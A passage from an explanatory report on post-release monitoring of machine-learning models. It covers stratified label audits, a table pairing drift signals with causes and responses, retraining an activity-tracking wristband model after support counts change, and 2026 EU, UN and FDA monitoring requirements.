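- thin states: 0.10 × √(0.40 × 0.60) = 0.049
- common states: 0.90 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.126

The thin states should therefore get 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.126), or 28% of the labels, although they supply only 10% of the inputs. With 300 labels, the two ways of choosing compare like this:

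| Method | Labels from thin states | Margin for overall accuracy | Margin for accuracy in thin states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 30 | ±2.6 points | ±18 points |
| Neyman allocation | 84 | ±2.0 points | ±10 points |

A random audit would need about 535 labels to get the overall margin down to two points.

The company must then weight the results by each group's share of inputs, so the overall estimate is 10% of the accuracy in thin states plus 90% of the accuracy in common ones. Without weighting, the model would get about 87% of the 300 chosen cases right, because the audit deliberately includes so many hard ones. Comparing that 87% with the 94.2% measured before release would wrongly suggest a serious failure.

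The split should change with the traffic. If the thin states' share of inputs rises to 25%, their share of the labels should rise to 54%. The formula's error rates were estimated before release and may be out of date. If the model made no errors in some state on the held-out data, the formula would give that state no labels, and nobody would notice if the model later started making errors there. Every common state should therefore get a minimum number of labels.

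With a minimum in place, the audit can still detect changes in common states. In Case 4, the state whose answers changed would get about 108 of the 300 labels, and errors among them would rise from about two to 23.

### Responding to the signals

The shift test can raise an alarm or not, and the live under-support rate and the labelled error rate can each rise or stay steady, which makes eight combinations. The table has only six rows because a shift alarm makes little difference once the under-support rate has risen.

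| Shift test | Under-support rate | Labelled error | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Steady | Steady | No important change | Carry on, and keep working on the weaknesses known at release |
| No alarm | Steady | Higher | The right answers have changed, or a new version is faulty | Check the labels, then run the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Alarm | Steady | Steady | A harmless change in the mix | Keep the model, and record the change |
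| Alarm | Steady | Higher | A change inside a coarse state, a broken data feed, or new answers as well as new inputs | Check the data feed, then examine the inputs that look most unusual |
| Either | Higher | Steady | Rare inputs that the model handles well, or too few labels to reveal the errors | Label more cases from the states that have grown |
| Either | Higher | Higher | A surge of inputs the model hasn't learned | Refer or decline them, and collect examples for retraining |

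The causes in the table are starting points for an investigation. Two things can change at once, for example when a product reaches a new country just as a guideline changes. A small rise in any one signal may also be due to chance, especially if the company checks all three every week.

The fourth row needs the most investigation. If the data feed is sound, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can show developers which inputs to examine. If the errors are concentrated among those inputs, developers should make them a separate state. The old support count for the coarse state was accurate, but it counted different kinds of inputs together.

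Restoring the previous version of the model helps only if the new version caused the problem. It would not have helped when the manufacturer began to count stairs as exercise, because every earlier version of the wristband's model had also learned the old rule.

Labels sometimes arrive too late to guide the first response. A lender that must wait a year for outcomes should act on a higher under-support rate at once, using the expected accuracy as a provisional estimate of the harm. If the shift test raises an alarm but the under-support rate is steady, the lender can't tell whether the change is harmful. It could ask experts to review a sample of recent applications, though their opinions are only a substitute for knowing who repaid. The lender needs the regular audit even if neither signal changes.

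Solozobov describes an earlier system in which the company's response to an alarm depends on how severe the alarm is and what kind of decision the model makes. The company can send more cases to human reviewers, switch to a more cautious policy, call a committee to review the model, or withdraw the new version. The severity comes from a weighted count of the monitors, out of four, that have passed their thresholds.

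The loan data shows a weakness of counting alarms. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and ran the monitors on each later year without adding artificial faults. Two of the four were already over their thresholds in 2009. The severity reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until 2018, as borrowers and lending standards changed. From 2012 all four monitors were over their thresholds, so another fault couldn't raise the score. Solozobov calls this a stress test, since a real lender would normally update its model during those years. Even so, a response plan should depend on which signals have changed as well as how many, and staff should be able to see the underlying numbers.

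### Updating the counts and repeating the checks

Suppose the wristband's developers find that pushchair walks have risen from 5% to 25% of readings. They stop the wristband from showing an activity when the wrist is still and the wearer is taking steps, and they ask wearers to label some of those readings. According to the learning curve used earlier, the model needs 121 examples of that state to reduce its error rate there to 15%. It has four, so the developers collect 117 more, from different people, and retrain the model.

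The state now meets the threshold, and the live under-support rate falls by 25 percentage points, even though just as many wearers are pushing pushchairs. If error rates elsewhere stay the same, the model's overall error rate falls from 19.5% to about 8.3%. The developers have to update the forecast when they install the new model, or the monitor will report the lower under-support rate as a change in users' behaviour.

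Only examples that the current model learned from should count towards its training support. Storing a million unlabelled pushchair readings would leave the count at four. The developers should also keep some of the new labelled examples for testing, because the 15% comes from a curve and may be wrong.

When a model declines to answer, the inputs it refers to people can supply the missing training data. If the company from the four cases refers 100 of every 1,000 inputs to its staff, their answers provide labels for exactly the states that lack them. An independent expert should check a sample of these labels, because the model will also learn the staff's mistakes.

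After several rounds of this, thin states will be much more common in the training data than in traffic, so the developers should keep a separate random sample of inputs to estimate frequencies.

A change in the right answers can also make old examples useless. The wristband's developers know which recordings show people climbing stairs, so they can relabel those as exercise and still count them. But a bank facing a new kind of fraud can't relabel old payments with a simple rule. If the old examples no longer show what fraud looks like in some state, the bank should stop counting them, and that state may suddenly become under-supported even though the inputs haven't changed.

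The developers should repeat the release checks when:

- **They install a new version of the model.** It may need more or fewer examples per state than the old one, so τ can change even if the data doesn't.
- **The product reaches new users, places or equipment.** The old frequencies may not apply, and the reference sample may be wrong.
- **The live under-support rate stays outside the forecast's interval.** The forecast no longer describes the traffic, even if accuracy is still acceptable.
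- **The right answers change.** Held-out tests and support counts both need correct labels.
- **Somebody adds a factor to the state definition.** The developers should recalculate the rate for old inputs under the new definition, so that they don't mistake the finer division for a shift.
- **An agreed period has passed.** Slow changes may never trigger an alarm, and a fresh audit can reveal them.

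Lavin and colleagues rate a system at the level of its least mature component. By that rule, a wristband with a new, barely tested motion sensor is no longer ready for release, even if the developers haven't changed the model.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires data checks before release and monitoring afterwards for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and to take account of the setting where the system will work. Providers must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan.

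In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 72 but left that main duty unchanged. It removed the European Commission's power to impose a template for the plan and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The amendments also postponed Article 10, but not Article 72, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats monitoring as compulsory since August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. It is unclear how this works in practice, because the rules that define high-risk systems also take effect only on those later dates.

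A UN forum approved Regulation 185 on automated driving in June 2026, but it isn't yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. Its recommendations aren't binding.

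| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Representative data, with relevant gaps identified | Performance monitoring under a written plan |
| UN Regulation 185 | Audited safety management, credible tests and evidence of no unreasonable risk | Continuous monitoring and reporting |
| FDA draft guidance | Evidence that the data represents the intended patients | A plan for monitoring performance |

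The two EU articles don't require a coverage estimate, and neither did the FDA's draft. UN News' summary of Regulation 185 in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* doesn't mention one. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs describe the draft rules as relying more on safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. Solozobov points out that the AI Act also doesn't specify how to monitor a model when outcomes are missing. A company could still use its forecast and its list of thin states as evidence that it had looked for the data gaps described in Article 10.
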